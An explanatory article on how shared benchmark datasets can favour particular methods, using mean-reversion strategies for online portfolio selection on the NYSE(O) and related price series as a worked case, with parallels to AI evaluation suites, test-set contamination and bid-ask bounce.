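# Do Shared Benchmark Datasets Favour Particular Methods? Mean Reversion in Online Portfolio Selection and the Case of AI Evaluation Suites

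## What it means for a benchmark to favour a method

Researchers in machine learning and many neighbouring fields compare methods by running them on the same public datasets. A benchmark is a dataset together with a rule for scoring results. Anyone who proposes a new method usually has to show that it scores higher than earlier methods, and readers take the higher score as evidence that the method is better in general. That inference can be wrong, because a dataset may have properties that suit one kind of method and that most other data lack.

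In online portfolio selection, very large gains on a benchmark have failed to carry over to some other data. The task is to divide wealth among assets anew each trading period, using only past prices. The field's most used dataset, NYSE(O), holds 22 years of daily prices for 36 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. *Empirical investigation of state-of-the-art mean reversion strategies for equity markets* (Moon, Kim and Moon, 2019) reports that three kinds of trading rule, all of which buy stocks that have recently fallen, multiplied wealth by more than ten trillion on NYSE(O), while buying and holding the stocks multiplied it by 14. On two of ten groups of S&P 500 stocks from 2000 to 2017, every such rule in the study ended with less wealth than buying and holding.

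### Shared datasets and evaluation suites

In the mid-1980s American funding agencies distrusted AI research, which had often fallen short of what researchers promised. The textbook chapter *Datasets* recounts that Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the defence research agency DARPA, had the National Institute of Standards and Technology prepare common speech datasets and graded his programme by results on them. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, made a collection of datasets available over the internet, and other researchers quickly began using it. Since then, researchers have usually split a dataset in two, used the training part however they liked, and ranked the finished methods on the test part.

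A shared dataset weakens the suspicion that a researcher has, knowingly or not, collected data that favour the new method. Scores are also very sensitive to the exact data, so laboratories could not compare results if each gathered its own test images, even by the same written procedure.

Sharing benchmarks can leave a field dependent on a few datasets. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, examined 103 benchmarking papers from four large conferences and found that the average paper used 4.1 datasets and more than 65% used three or fewer. Scores on those few datasets matter a great deal. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes beating the previous best score as the main justification for a new algorithm.

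Developers of general AI models rarely rely on a single dataset, since the same model answers questions, writes code and works through documents. They use an evaluation suite, a fixed collection of tasks whose results are combined to compare AI systems. One current example is the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. A set of 91 tasks from simulated workplace projects counts for 15% of the index, as does a set of 3,000 open-answer questions. These tasks and weights are choices, and *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) showed in experiments that a different mix of questions can change the ranking of models.

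### The portfolio problem

Li and Hoi (2012), in *Online Portfolio Selection*, state the problem in a widely adopted form. A market has m assets and runs for n trading periods, here days. The price relative of an asset is its closing price divided by its previous closing price, so 1.02 means a rise of 2%. The vector xₜ lists the price relatives of all m assets on day t. Before day t begins, the investor chooses a portfolio vector bₜ, which lists the fraction of wealth in each asset. The fractions add up to 1 and none may be negative, so the investor cannot bet on a fall by selling borrowed stock. The investor may use prices only up to day t − 1.

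During day t wealth changes by the factor bₜ·xₜ, the average of the price relatives weighted by the portfolio. The whole sum stays invested, so the daily factors multiply. An investor who starts with S₀ has, after n days, the cumulative wealth

Sₙ = S₀ × (b₁·x₁) × (b₂·x₂) × … × (bₙ·xₙ)

With S₀ = 1, this is what one unit of starting money has become. The basic model leaves out trading costs, lets the investor trade any quantity at the closing price, and assumes those trades don't affect prices. All three simplifications help rules that trade a lot.

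Two simple strategies serve as baselines. Buy-and-hold splits the money equally among the assets on the first day and never trades again. The equally weighted portfolio rebalanced daily starts the same way but restores the equal split every day, by selling a little of whatever did better than average and buying a little of whatever did worse.

Li and Hoi illustrate the difference with a classical example, which works just as well with two stocks. Stock B stays at a price of 1, while stock A alternates between 1 and 2.

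| Day | Price of A | Price relative of A | Wealth, buy-and-hold | Wealth, rebalanced daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.6875 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.2656 |

Both investors have 1.5 after the first day. The holder has 1.0 in A and 0.5 in B, so two thirds of the holder's money is in A when it falls. The rebalancer moves 0.25 from A to B and has 0.75 in each. When A halves, the holder is left with 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the rebalancer with 0.375 + 0.75 = 1.125. The rebalancer's wealth grows by a factor of 9/8 every two days, reaching 81/64, or about 1.27, after four days, even though neither stock has gained anything over that time.

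The gain depends heavily on the size of the swing. If A rises by a fraction r and then returns to its starting price, the rebalancer earns r²/(4(1 + r)) over the two days. That is 12.5% for the doubling in the table, but only about 0.01% for a swing of 2%, which is closer to a real stock's daily move. A ten-trillion-fold gain over the 5,651 days of NYSE(O) requires an average gain of about 0.53% a day. Rules that achieve this must shift money towards fallen stocks far more forcefully than equal rebalancing does.

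Now suppose A doubles on each of the four days. Buy-and-hold ends with 8.5 and the rebalanced portfolio with about 5.06, because the rebalancer keeps selling A as it rises. Changing only the prices has reversed the ranking of the two strategies.

### Dataset-method fit and the dataset selection effect

A simple formula makes it easier to say what happened there. Write the score of method m on dataset d as

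score(m, d) = q(m) + h(d) + f(m, d) + noise

Here q(m) is the method's general quality, meaning its average over all the datasets that a claim is about, and h(d) is how easy the dataset is for every method. The dataset-method fit, f(m, d), is the part of the score that comes from the match between this method and this dataset. When two methods are compared on one dataset, h(d) cancels out, but the differences in quality and fit both remain, and a reader who sees only the scores cannot separate them.

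Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use a more elaborate decomposition of this type for AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. It includes a term for each pairing of model and benchmark, and they do not assume that this term transfers to a new benchmark. They also prove that no number of extra tasks of the same kind can average this term out, so doing that requires more benchmarks.

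Alternating prices fit any rule that bets on price reversals. *On-Line Portfolio Selection with Moving Average Reversion* (2012) includes an artificial alternating sequence that it says "perfectly fits" the assumption behind two earlier rules. Real prices show the same effect less cleanly. *Gated Payoff-Weighted Net Profit Maximization For Online Portfolio Selection With Transaction Costs* (Xie, Lin and Ching, 2026) tested a new rule on nine datasets. The rule beat all thirteen competitors on NYSE(O) and three more of the field's standard series, but ranked in the middle on the other five datasets. It builds on a forecast that prices will return towards their recent average. On the four favourable series, the stock with the highest forecast delivered 14–30% of its predicted advantage over the average stock. On the other five datasets it delivered at most 7%, and on two of them it did slightly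 worse than the average stock.

If researchers tested on a large and fair sample of datasets, it would matter little that a method happened to suit one of them, since good and bad matches would roughly offset each other. The dataset selection effect is the distortion caused by an unfair sample. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) describes the crudest way to produce it, which is to use enough computing power to run experiments on many datasets and then report only those on which the new method wins.

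*The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) shows how selecting datasets can make a poor method look good. The archive then held 85 datasets for classifying time series, such as heartbeats or the outlines of leaves. Dau and colleagues invented a deliberately silly method, which throws away the first quarter of every series and then applies a standard distance measure. They then picked 20 datasets on which it beat the same measure applied to the full series, and reported the results accurately. Over all 85 datasets the method won on 19 and lost or drew on 66, counting a win as a cut in the error rate of at least one percentage point. A field can skew a comparison in the same way without anyone cheating, by drifting towards a handful of datasets for convenience.

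### Test-set reuse and contamination

Scores can also mislead for reasons unrelated to the match between methods and datasets. One is test-set reuse. When researchers tune methods over many rounds against the same test data, the methods can come to fit its chance features. If 1,000 programs each answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the best will typically get about 66 right. Anyone who picks that program for its score should expect it to get only about 50 of the next hundred right. Liao and colleagues note, however, that years of reuse have led to little or no such overfitting on several popular benchmarks, most of them for classification.

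Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for coding models, consists of 500 problems from public software repositories, each with a known human-written fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the frontier models tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. The ranking might still hold if every model had seen the same material and benefited equally. But exposure is usually unequal, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that a worse model may then rank higher because it was better prepared for the test.

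Liao and colleagues distinguish between the internal and external validity of a benchmark. Internal validity is whether a comparison holds for one dataset and one scoring rule. External validity is whether the result carries over to other datasets and to the broader task the benchmark stands for. Test-set reuse and contamination damage internal validity. Dataset-method fit and the dataset selection effect damage external validity, and can do so even when every score is correct and every method was developed honestly.

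New test examples from the same source help distinguish an advantage due to reuse or contamination from one due to fit. The first should disappear on the new examples, provided they are not in the training data. An advantage due to fit will remain, because the new examples share whatever property suited the method. This check is hardly possible with price series, since the New York Stock Exchange has only one price history for 1962–1984. Prices from a later period are a new sample, but the market may have changed in kind.

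### Three outcomes on fresh data

Fresh data are data that played no part in developing the methods or choosing the benchmark. Suppose method A scores 80 points on the original benchmark and method B scores 70. Three things can happen to A's lead on fresh data, illustrated here with invented scores.

| Outcome on fresh data | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores fall, the order holds | 70 | 60 | 10 |
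| Shrinkage | 70 | 67 | 3 |
| Ranking reversal | 70 | 74 | −4 |

A drop in scores that all methods share often matters least, because it can leave their ranking unchanged. *Datasets* describes an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures. Every model's accuracy dropped, by an amount equal to about five years of progress, but the models that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones. Anyone who had used the benchmark to choose a model would still have chosen well. The ranking can survive a much bigger change. *ImageNot* (2024) reports that the main model designs of the ImageNet years rank identically on a dataset chosen for its contrast with ImageNet. The Max Planck article warns, however, that this stability does not extend to the multi-task suites on which developers now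 compare language models.

Shrinkage means that the lead becomes smaller but keeps its sign. Some shrinkage is expected even with a sound benchmark, because the top method's position in a table is usually partly due to luck. Shrinkage well beyond that suggests that part of the original lead came from fit, reuse or contamination. Shrinkage also matters when choosing a method, because a small true advantage may not justify a costly or complicated one.

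A ranking reversal occurs when the method that led on the benchmark trails on new data. This can be noise if the two methods are nearly equal. When the original lead was large, it means that the benchmark favoured the wrong method for the new data. The same would happen to an investor who chose a method using the alternating prices and then applied it to a stock that doubled four days running.

For both trading rules and AI systems, the question is which of these outcomes follows when researchers use fresh data to test the methods that lead on a field's shared datasets, and how much of the change comes from the choice of datasets.

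## How mean-reversion strategies choose a portfolio

Thomas Cover, an information theorist at Stanford University, proposed the founding algorithm of online portfolio selection, the universal portfolio, in 1991. It does not forecast prices, and its guarantee holds for every possible price series. Mean-reversion strategies lack such guarantees and rely instead on one particular pattern in prices.

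### Cover's universal portfolio

A constant rebalanced portfolio extends daily rebalancing from equal shares to any fixed split, such as 70% in one stock and 30% in another. Once a price series is over, anyone can calculate which fixed split would have earned the most, but nobody can know it in advance. Cover's answer was to divide the starting money evenly among all possible fixed splits, as if hiring a separate manager for each, and never to move money between the managers. The investor ends up with the managers' average wealth. The combined portfolio for the next day is

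bₜ₊₁ = ∫ b Sₜ(b) db / ∫ Sₜ(b) db

where Sₜ(b) is the wealth that the fixed split b has built up by day t, and the integrals run over all splits. Splits that have done well count for more because their managers have more money.

In the earlier example of the alternating stock, the best fixed split is the equal one, which turns 1 into about 130,000 over 200 days. The universal portfolio reaches only about 35,000, roughly a quarter as much, because most of its managers hold worse splits. Its daily growth rate is still close to that of the equal split, at 5.4% against 6.1%, and the gap shrinks as the series gets longer.

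*Can We Learn to Beat the Best Stock* (Borodin, El-Yaniv and Gogan, 2004) gives the guarantee for a refined version of the algorithm. With m stocks over n days, the best fixed split earns at most on the order of n^((m−1)/2) times the algorithm's wealth. Compound growth eventually outpaces any such factor, so the gap between the two daily growth rates shrinks to zero however prices move. Researchers call an algorithm with this last property universal.

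For a realistic number of stocks, the guarantee is very weak. With the 36 stocks and 5,651 days of NYSE(O), the factor is about 10⁶⁵, leaving aside a constant, while the best fixed split multiplied wealth by only 251. The universal portfolio could have lost practically everything without violating the guarantee. It actually multiplied wealth by 27, but Borodin and colleagues got the same result by rebalancing to equal shares every day.

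Using the best fixed split as the benchmark is a further limitation. A fixed split's wealth is a product of daily factors, so shuffling the days doesn't change it. In the alternating example, two doublings and two halvings give the daily rebalancer the same 1.27 in any order. The universal portfolio's wealth is an average of such products, so it doesn't depend on the order of the days either, and it can never exceed the wealth of the best fixed split. The best fixed split is the right target if each day's price relatives are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. But if today's prices help predict tomorrow's, a rule that uses the order of the days can do better.

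Such a rule will do badly on some price series, so its designers can't promise that it will keep up with the best fixed split on all of them. Borodin and colleagues point out that an investor can restore the guarantee by placing a fixed fraction of the starting money in a universal algorithm. With 1% set aside, total wealth can never fall below 1% of what the investor would have had by putting all the money in that algorithm. This protection ties up little money, but it doesn't guarantee how the other 99% will do.

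### Anticor

Borodin and colleagues called their rule Anticor, for anti-correlation. They assumed that the stocks in a portfolio grow at similar rates in the long run, so a stock that has pulled ahead will slow down and one that has lagged will catch up. Anticor uses the logarithms of the price relatives from two consecutive windows of w days each.

1. For each stock i, calculate its average log price relative in the recent window, μ(i).
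2. For each pair, calculate the correlation M(i, j) between stock i's values in the older window and stock j's values in the recent one. A positive number means that j has lately moved as i did one window earlier.
3. Wherever μ(i) > μ(j) and M(i, j) > 0, register a claim to move money from i to j:

claim(i→j) = M(i, j) + max(0, −M(i, i)) + max(0, −M(j, j))

4. Divide stock i's share of wealth, b(i), among the claims on it:

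transfer(i→j) = b(i) × claim(i→j) / Σₖ claim(i→k)

The last two terms increase the claim when either stock has tended to reverse its own earlier moves. Suppose 20% of wealth is in stock i, which has a claim of 0.6 towards j and 0.2 towards k. Anticor then moves 15% of wealth to j and 5% to k. It sells the entire holding if there is any positive claim, however small, and the relative sizes of the claims determine only how the proceeds are split.

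Anticor's results vary a lot with the window length, w, and short windows give very noisy correlations. With w = 2, each correlation is calculated from two points and is always 1 or −1, unless a stock's values are constant. Borodin and colleagues therefore split the money equally among versions with windows from 2 to 30 days. They also ran Anticor a second time, treating these versions as stocks.

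### PAMR

*PAMR* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2012), short for passive-aggressive mean reversion, dropped the correlations and used only the last day's price relatives. It is adapted from a classification method that keeps its current solution after a correct answer and changes it after a wrong one. PAMR treats a high return as a wrong answer, because it means that the portfolio holds stocks that have just risen.

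The new portfolio is the one closest to the current portfolio bₜ that would have kept the last day's return at or below a threshold ε:

minimise ½‖b − bₜ‖² subject to b·xₜ ≤ ε

So PAMR looks for a portfolio that would have done badly yesterday, on the expectation that yesterday's losers will be today's winners. If some fractions may temporarily be negative, the solution is

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − τ(xₜ − x̄ₜ), with τ = max(0, (bₜ·xₜ − ε) / ‖xₜ − x̄ₜ‖²)

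Here x̄ₜ is the average price relative, which the formula subtracts from each stock's price relative. This moves money from stocks that beat the average to stocks that trailed it. A step of size τ lowers b·xₜ by τ‖xₜ − x̄ₜ‖², so the formula for τ gives the step that brings the return down to the threshold. A final projection finds the nearest portfolio without negative fractions. It subtracts the same number from every entry and sets any negative results to zero, with the number chosen so that the fractions add up to 1.

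Three invented stocks show how this works. The investor held a third of the money in each on day 5.

| Stock | Closing prices, days 1 to 5 | Price relative, day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 48, 49, 49, 50, 49 | 0.98 |
| B | 55, 53, 51, 50, 51 | 1.02 |
| C | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 1.00 |

The portfolio's return factor on day 5 was 1.00, and so was the average price relative. The deviations from the average are −0.02, 0.02 and 0, and their squares sum to 0.0008. With a threshold of 0.99, τ is (1.00 − 0.99)/0.0008 = 12.5. Stock A's weight rises by 12.5 × 0.02 = 0.25 and stock B's falls by the same amount, so the new portfolio is (0.583, 0.083, 0.333). Its return factor on day 5 would have been exactly 0.99.

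In their experiments, however, Li and colleagues set the threshold to 0.5. No permitted portfolio can meet that threshold on a day when no stock has halved. The formula still gives τ = 0.5/0.0008 = 625 and a portfolio of (12.8, −12.2, 0.3) before projection. The projection turns this into (1, 0, 0), with all the money in stock A. In practice, the "smallest change" is therefore often very large. With several dozen stocks, the sum of squares is larger and the step is shorter, so PAMR can end up holding a few of the day's worst performers instead of one.

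Li and colleagues describe it as an open question whether PAMR is universal, but an example in their own paper shows that it is not, at least for the threshold used there. One stock halves every day and another doubles. With a threshold of 1, PAMR's wealth stays at 5/4 of its starting value after the first day, while the best fixed split multiplies its wealth by 2ⁿ over n days. With the threshold of 0.5, PAMR does worse because the formula puts everything into the halving stock after the first day and keeps it there.

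### The DJIA failure and OLMAR

PAMR did poorly on DJIA, one of the six standard price series, which covers the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones Industrial Average from January 2001 to January 2003. Starting wealth of 1 fell to 0.76 with buy-and-hold and to 0.68 with PAMR. Lowering PAMR's threshold, which strengthens its bet on price reversal, generally raised its wealth on the other series but reduced it on this one.

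To find out why, Li and colleagues tested a simple rule that weights each stock in proportion to how far it trailed the best stock on the previous day. The rule made an average daily gain on each of the other five series but lost an average of 0.015% a day on the DJIA series. They concluded that price reversal, at least of the kind PAMR needs, may not exist in that series.

That conclusion goes further than the test supports, because the test compares the rule with zero while the whole market was falling. The average stock lost more per day than the test rule did. PAMR's average daily return was also slightly better than the market's, though the difference could easily be chance. PAMR still ended with less money because its returns varied more, which reduces compound growth. For example, a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99% of the original money. The figures are consistent with a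 weak price reversal that was too small to make up for the risk of holding so few stocks.

PAMR's designers, Li, Hoi and colleagues, instead blamed the DJIA result on the rule's reliance on a single day, since Anticor, which uses longer windows, had reached 2.29 on the same series. PAMR in effect forecasts that each price will return to where it was one day earlier, so the forecast fails when a price falls two days in a row. In *Moving Average Reversion Strategy for On-line Portfolio Selection* (2015), they state that the DJIA result motivated their new rule, OLMAR (online moving average reversion), which they had first published in a shorter 2012 paper.

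In one of their artificial markets, a stock doubles daily for three days, halves daily for three days, and repeats the cycle, and the only alternative is cash. PAMR sells after the first rise and misses the next two, then buys after the first fall and holds the stock through the next two. It loses half its money every six days, whereas rebalancing daily to half stock and half cash would have gained 42%.

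OLMAR replaces yesterday's price with the average of the last w closing prices. If pₜ is the latest price, the forecast price relative is

x̃ₜ₊₁ = (pₜ + pₜ₋₁ + … + pₜ₋w₊₁) / (w pₜ)

A stock below its recent average has a forecast above 1. OLMAR then looks for the smallest change of portfolio that lifts the forecast return to a threshold:

minimise ½‖b − bₜ‖² subject to b·x̃ₜ₊₁ ≥ ε

The solution has the same form as PAMR's, with the sign turned round:

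bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + λ(x̃ₜ₊₁ − x̃avg), with λ = max(0, (ε − bₜ·x̃ₜ₊₁) / ‖x̃ₜ₊₁ − x̃avg‖²)

where x̃avg is the average forecast over all stocks. The same projection follows. The usual settings are w = 5 and ε = 10. A threshold of 10 asks for a portfolio expected to grow tenfold in a day, which is as unattainable as PAMR's 0.5 and has the same effect.

In the three-stock example, the five-day averages are 49, 52 and 50. Dividing these by the latest prices gives forecasts of 1, 52/51 = 1.0196 and 1. Starting from equal shares, λ is about 35,000 and the portfolio before projection is roughly (−229, 459, −229), so after projection OLMAR puts everything into stock B. B had risen the day before but was still below its five-day average. PAMR also favours stocks expected to recover, but it put everything into A, which had fallen that day and was no lower than its five-day average.

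In the artificial market with three rises and three falls, OLMAR with a five-day window doubles its money every six days. On the DJIA series, *On-Line Portfolio Selection with Moving Average Reversion* reports a final wealth of 2.06. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because the earlier failure on that series had shaped OLMAR's rule. The improvement also depended on the type of average. Li and colleagues later tried a version that uses all past prices and gives recent ones more weight. It beat the five-day version on the five other standard series but reached a final wealth of only 1.20 on the DJIA series.

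### TCO

Rules that move most of the portfolio every day incur large trading costs. In the model most papers use, the investor pays a fixed percentage of every amount bought or sold. If that percentage is 0.1%, moving everything from one stock to another costs about 0.2% of wealth. Doing so on each of the 252 trading days in a year reduces wealth by about 40%.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Transaction cost optimization for online portfolio selection*, built a penalty for trading into the choice of portfolio. Their framework, TCO, maximises the expected logarithm of the return while penalising the sum of the absolute changes in the portfolio. For a single forecast x̃, the problem is

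maximise log(b·x̃) − c × Σᵢ |bᵢ − b̂ᵢ|

where b̂ is the portfolio as price moves have left it at the close, before any trading, and c sets the size of the penalty.

PAMR and OLMAR square the change in the portfolio, so their penalty on a very small trade is close to nothing and some trade nearly always looks worthwhile. TCO uses absolute values, so the first cent moved adds as much to the penalty as any later one. Moving a small amount from stock i to stock j raises the first term by (x̃ⱼ − x̃ᵢ)/(b̂·x̃) and the penalty by 2c per unit moved. If no pair of stocks has a forecast gap large enough to offset that penalty, TCO makes no trades, not even to restore the previous day's weights.

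With OLMAR's forecasts in the three-stock example, the gap between B and the other two stocks is about 0.0195 after the division. TCO would buy B if c were 0.005 and do nothing if c were 0.01. The penalty therefore filters out trades with a small expected benefit, including many of the small adjustments that other rules make daily, but it doesn't improve the forecasts.

### The assumption behind all four rules

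Anticor, PAMR, OLMAR and TCO all rely on stocks that have recently done worse than the others doing better than them next. A simple identity shows how much depends on this. On any day, the gain of a portfolio b over equal shares is

Σᵢ (bᵢ − 1/m)(xᵢ − x̄)

If a strategy holds only one stock, its gain over an equally weighted portfolio that day is the stock's price relative minus the average price relative. Before costs, it can therefore grow faster than a portfolio rebalanced daily to equal weights only if the recent losers it picks beat the average stock the next day often enough, and by enough, to make up for the extra risk.

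The assumption is about relative performance, so it can hold even if a fallen price does not recover. If good news lifts some stocks on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, buying Monday's laggards is profitable even though no price has reversed. In 1990, the finance researchers Andrew Lo and Craig MacKinlay traced profits from buying losers to such delayed common movements. Anticor checks for these delays directly, moving money between two stocks only when one has recently moved as the other did earlier. PAMR and OLMAR have no comparable check and make the same large bets whether or not recent ones have made money.

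## Why the standard price series reward these strategies

Whether such large bets pay depends on the price series. In four of the six standard series, stocks that had just fallen behind clearly outperformed the average stock the next day. A very simple rule was enough to profit from this.

### The six series

Cover introduced NYSE(O) in *Universal Portfolios* (1991). Borodin and colleagues added TSE, SP500 and DJIA in 2004. The PAMR paper later added MSCI and NYSE(N), which continues NYSE(O) with the 23 stocks that had not disappeared through mergers or bankruptcies.

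| Series | Assets | Period | Trading days | Wealth from buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE(O) | 36 New York stocks | July 1962 – December 1984 | 5,651 | 14.50 |
| NYSE(N) | 23 New York stocks | January 1985 – June 2010 | 6,431 | 18.06 |
| TSE | 88 Toronto stocks | January 1994 – December 1998 | 1,259 | 1.61 |
| SP500 | 25 large US stocks | January 1998 – January 2003 | 1,276 | 1.34 |
| DJIA | 30 large US stocks | January 2001 – January 2003 | 507 | 0.76 |
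| MSCI | 24 national stock indices | April 2006 – March 2010 | 1,043 | 0.91 |

The six series differ greatly. Every stock in NYSE(O) rose over the period, while 25 of the 30 in DJIA fell, and *Online Learning of Commission Avoidant Portfolio Ensembles* (2016) calls DJIA the hardest of the six to trade profitably. The series are not fully independent, however, because their dates overlap. DJIA's two years lie entirely within SP500's five, and NYSE(N) covers the dates of all four shorter series.

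### The simplest rule and the effect of compounding

Moon and colleagues reduced the mean-reversion idea to two rules that involve no optimisation. SMR puts all the money each day into the stock that did worst the day before. SMAR does the same with the stock furthest below its recent average price. These rules matched or beat PAMR, OLMAR and TCO, and one or the other gave the best result on five of the six series. The optimisation in PAMR, OLMAR and TCO therefore contributed little to their success.

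On NYSE(O), without trading costs, SMR turns a starting wealth of 1 into 4.39 × 10¹⁵, about 300 trillion times as much as buy-and-hold. Such numbers are easier to compare as daily log growth, which is the natural logarithm of final wealth, divided by the number of days. When daily changes are small, this is close to the average percentage gain per day.

| Strategy on NYSE(O), no costs | Final wealth | Daily log growth |
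|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 14.5 | 0.05% |
| Best fixed split, in hindsight | 251 | 0.10% |
| Anticor, windows of 2 to 30 days | 17 million | 0.29% |
| SMR | 4.39 × 10¹⁵ | 0.64% |

SMR gains about 0.59 percentage points a day more than buy-and-hold, and compounding over 5,651 days turns this lead into the gap in final wealth. With half its daily growth, SMR would have ended with 66 million. A small error in the daily returns, for example from prices at which nobody could have traded, can therefore change final wealth by many orders of magnitude.

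Borodin and colleagues made a similar conversion for readers who might distrust Anticor's "unbelievable returns", noting that 17 million corresponds to less than 0.3% a day. (For a second version, which reached 239 million, they give 0.75%, but the correct figure is 0.34%.) This is only partly reassuring, because at 0.3% a day an investor's money more than doubles every year, and at SMR's growth rate it grows fivefold.

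Final wealth also makes long series look more favourable than short ones. When Xie and colleagues ran PAMR with a trading cost, it multiplied wealth by 5,689 on NYSE(N) and by only 6 on MSCI. The total was larger on NYSE(N) because that series has six times as many days, even though daily growth was lower there, at 0.13% against 0.17% on MSCI.

### Kin Ark and other volatile stocks

A large part of the NYSE(O) result comes from a single stock, Kin Ark. Cover chose it as an example in 1991, together with Iroquois Brands, because both were volatile. Over the 22 years, Iroquois rose by a factor of 8.9 and Kin Ark by 4.1, but an investor who restored a 55/45 split between them every day would have multiplied their wealth by 73.6. With IBM and Coca-Cola, whose prices moved closely together, Cover's algorithm barely beat the two stocks. Kin Ark's swings were so large that an investor who used daily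 loans to double their position in it would have lost practically everything, even though the stock quadrupled.

Moon and colleagues calculated what an investor could have earned from Kin Ark alone on NYSE(O). Holding the stock only on days after it had fallen multiplies wealth by 2.15 × 10⁹, compared with 2.05 for holding it throughout. The 2.05 conflicts with Cover's 4.13, which Moon and colleagues give for the later NYSE(N) period, so they may have swapped the two figures. With either figure, holding the stock throughout earned far less than an investor could have made from its recorded daily reversals.

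The PAMR paper tested how much the strategy's results on NYSE(O) depended on Kin Ark, one of the dataset's 36 stocks, by removing it. Final wealth fell from 5.14 × 10¹⁵ to 1.27 × 10⁸, a factor of about 40 million. Daily growth fell by about half, from 0.64% to 0.33%. That was still about seven times the daily growth of buy-and-hold, so the other 35 stocks also suited PAMR very well.

The designers found a similar pattern within NYSE(N) when they compared its five most volatile stocks with its five least volatile. PAMR multiplied wealth by 139,000 on the most volatile stocks and by 132 on the least volatile, while buy-and-hold multiplied it by 9 and 25. Some of this difference is expected, because any rule that predicts price swings correctly can profit more when the swings are larger.

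Xie and colleagues ran a related test on their own rule, which discounts a stock's forecast when such forecasts have recently done badly. They compared it with AOLNPM, an earlier rule that uses the same kind of forecast without the discount. For each series, they removed the stock in which their rule had held the most money on average, then ran both rules again. On NYSE(O), where that stock had made up 42% of the portfolio on average, the new rule ended with 4,567 times as much wealth as AOLNPM with the stock included and 16.8 times as much without it.

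On TSE, removing one of the 88 stocks reversed the ranking, and the new rule went from finishing with 2.7 times AOLNPM's wealth to finishing with 0.6 times. This is not very surprising, because the original lead was well within the range of chance. The test is also harsh on the new rule, since its own holdings determined which stock to remove. It still led on eight of the nine series, which suggests that its advantage did not come entirely from one lucky stock per series. But both rules bet on price reversals, so the comparison cannot show how much either would have gained over buy-and-hold without the removed stock.

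### How much of the forecast gain materialised

Xie and colleagues measure price reversal more directly, on the six standard series and three later ones. They make forecasts using a moving average in which each price counts half as much as the next more recent one. They then take the asset with the highest forecast and compare its predicted lead over the average asset with its actual lead.

| Series | Period | Predicted lead per day | Actual lead per day | Share realised |
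|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE(O) | 1962–1984 | 2.43% | 0.74% | 0.30 |
| MSCI | 2006–2010 | 1.31% | 0.33% | 0.26 |
| TSE | 1994–1998 | 4.37% | 0.64% | 0.15 |
| NYSE(N) | 1985–2010 | 2.26% | 0.31% | 0.14 |
| SP500 | 1998–2003 | 2.66% | 0.19% | 0.07 |
| DJIA | 2001–2003 | 2.91% | 0.10% | 0.04 |
| Dow Jones stocks | 2008–2016 | 1.70% | 0.01% | 0.00 |
| Dow Jones stocks | 2019–2023 | 1.92% | −0.06% | −0.03 |
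| Shanghai stocks (SZ50) | 2014–2018 | 1.53% | −0.09% | −0.06 |

Even on the most favourable series, only 30% of the predicted lead materialised. The rules succeeded there because that 30% was worth 0.74% a day. Predicted leads were similar on DJIA and SP500, but a much smaller share materialised.

The share also determines when a trade is worth making. Suppose that moving money from one stock to another costs a fraction c of the amount, and that a share β of any predicted lead materialises. Moving money then pays on average only if

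predicted lead > c/β

With a cost of 0.1%, the predicted lead must exceed 0.33% on NYSE(O), where β is 0.30, and 2.5% on DJIA, where β is 0.04. If β is zero or negative, no predicted lead is large enough to cover the cost.

Some of these estimates are much more precise than others. If the chosen stock's daily return typically differs from the average stock's by three percentage points, the average over DJIA's 507 days has a standard error of about 0.13 points. DJIA's observed lead of 0.10 points is therefore compatible with no price reversal at all, and also with a true lead as large as NYSE(N)'s. For NYSE(O), even a typical difference of five points would give a standard error of only 0.07 points, so its lead of 0.74 points is far too large to be chance.

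The table shows that recent losers strongly tended to do better the next day on NYSE(O), and that the same pattern appeared to a smaller degree on three other standard series. The cause is less certain. The recorded prices may exaggerate the reversals, the choice of stocks may have contributed, and the markets of the time may have behaved differently from later ones.

### Bid-ask bounce and coarse price steps

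At any moment a stock has two prices. An investor who sells immediately gets the bid, and one who buys immediately pays the slightly higher ask. The closing price is normally the price of the day's last trade, which may have been at either. The recorded price can therefore jump between the two even if the stock's value hasn't changed. This is called bid-ask bounce.

Roll (1984), in *A Simple Implicit Measure of the Effective Bid-Ask Spread*, showed that this bounce makes successive price changes negatively correlated even in a perfectly efficient market. The lecture note *Trading costs* derives the formula for a stock of constant value. Let s be the spread between bid and ask, and suppose each closing price is equally likely to be one or the other. Three closing prices in a row can then form eight equally likely sequences. Both price changes differ from zero only in bid-ask-bid and ask-bid-ask,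 and in each case their product is −s². The covariance of successive changes is therefore

cov = (2/8) × (−s²) = −s²/4, which gives s = 2√(−cov)

Suppose the bid is $5.00 and the ask is $5.125. The covariance is −0.125²/4, or about −0.0039, and the formula recovers the spread of $0.125.

One mean-reversion strategy is to hold this stock only on days after its price has fallen. The price falls only when it moves from the ask to the bid, which happens on a quarter of all days. The next day, it returns to the ask half the time, for a recorded gain of 2.5%, and otherwise stays at the bid. Over the 5,651 days of NYSE(O), the strategy would turn 1 into about 38 million at the recorded prices, even though the stock's value never changed. A real investor who bought at the ask and sold at the bid would lose 2.4% on every round trip.

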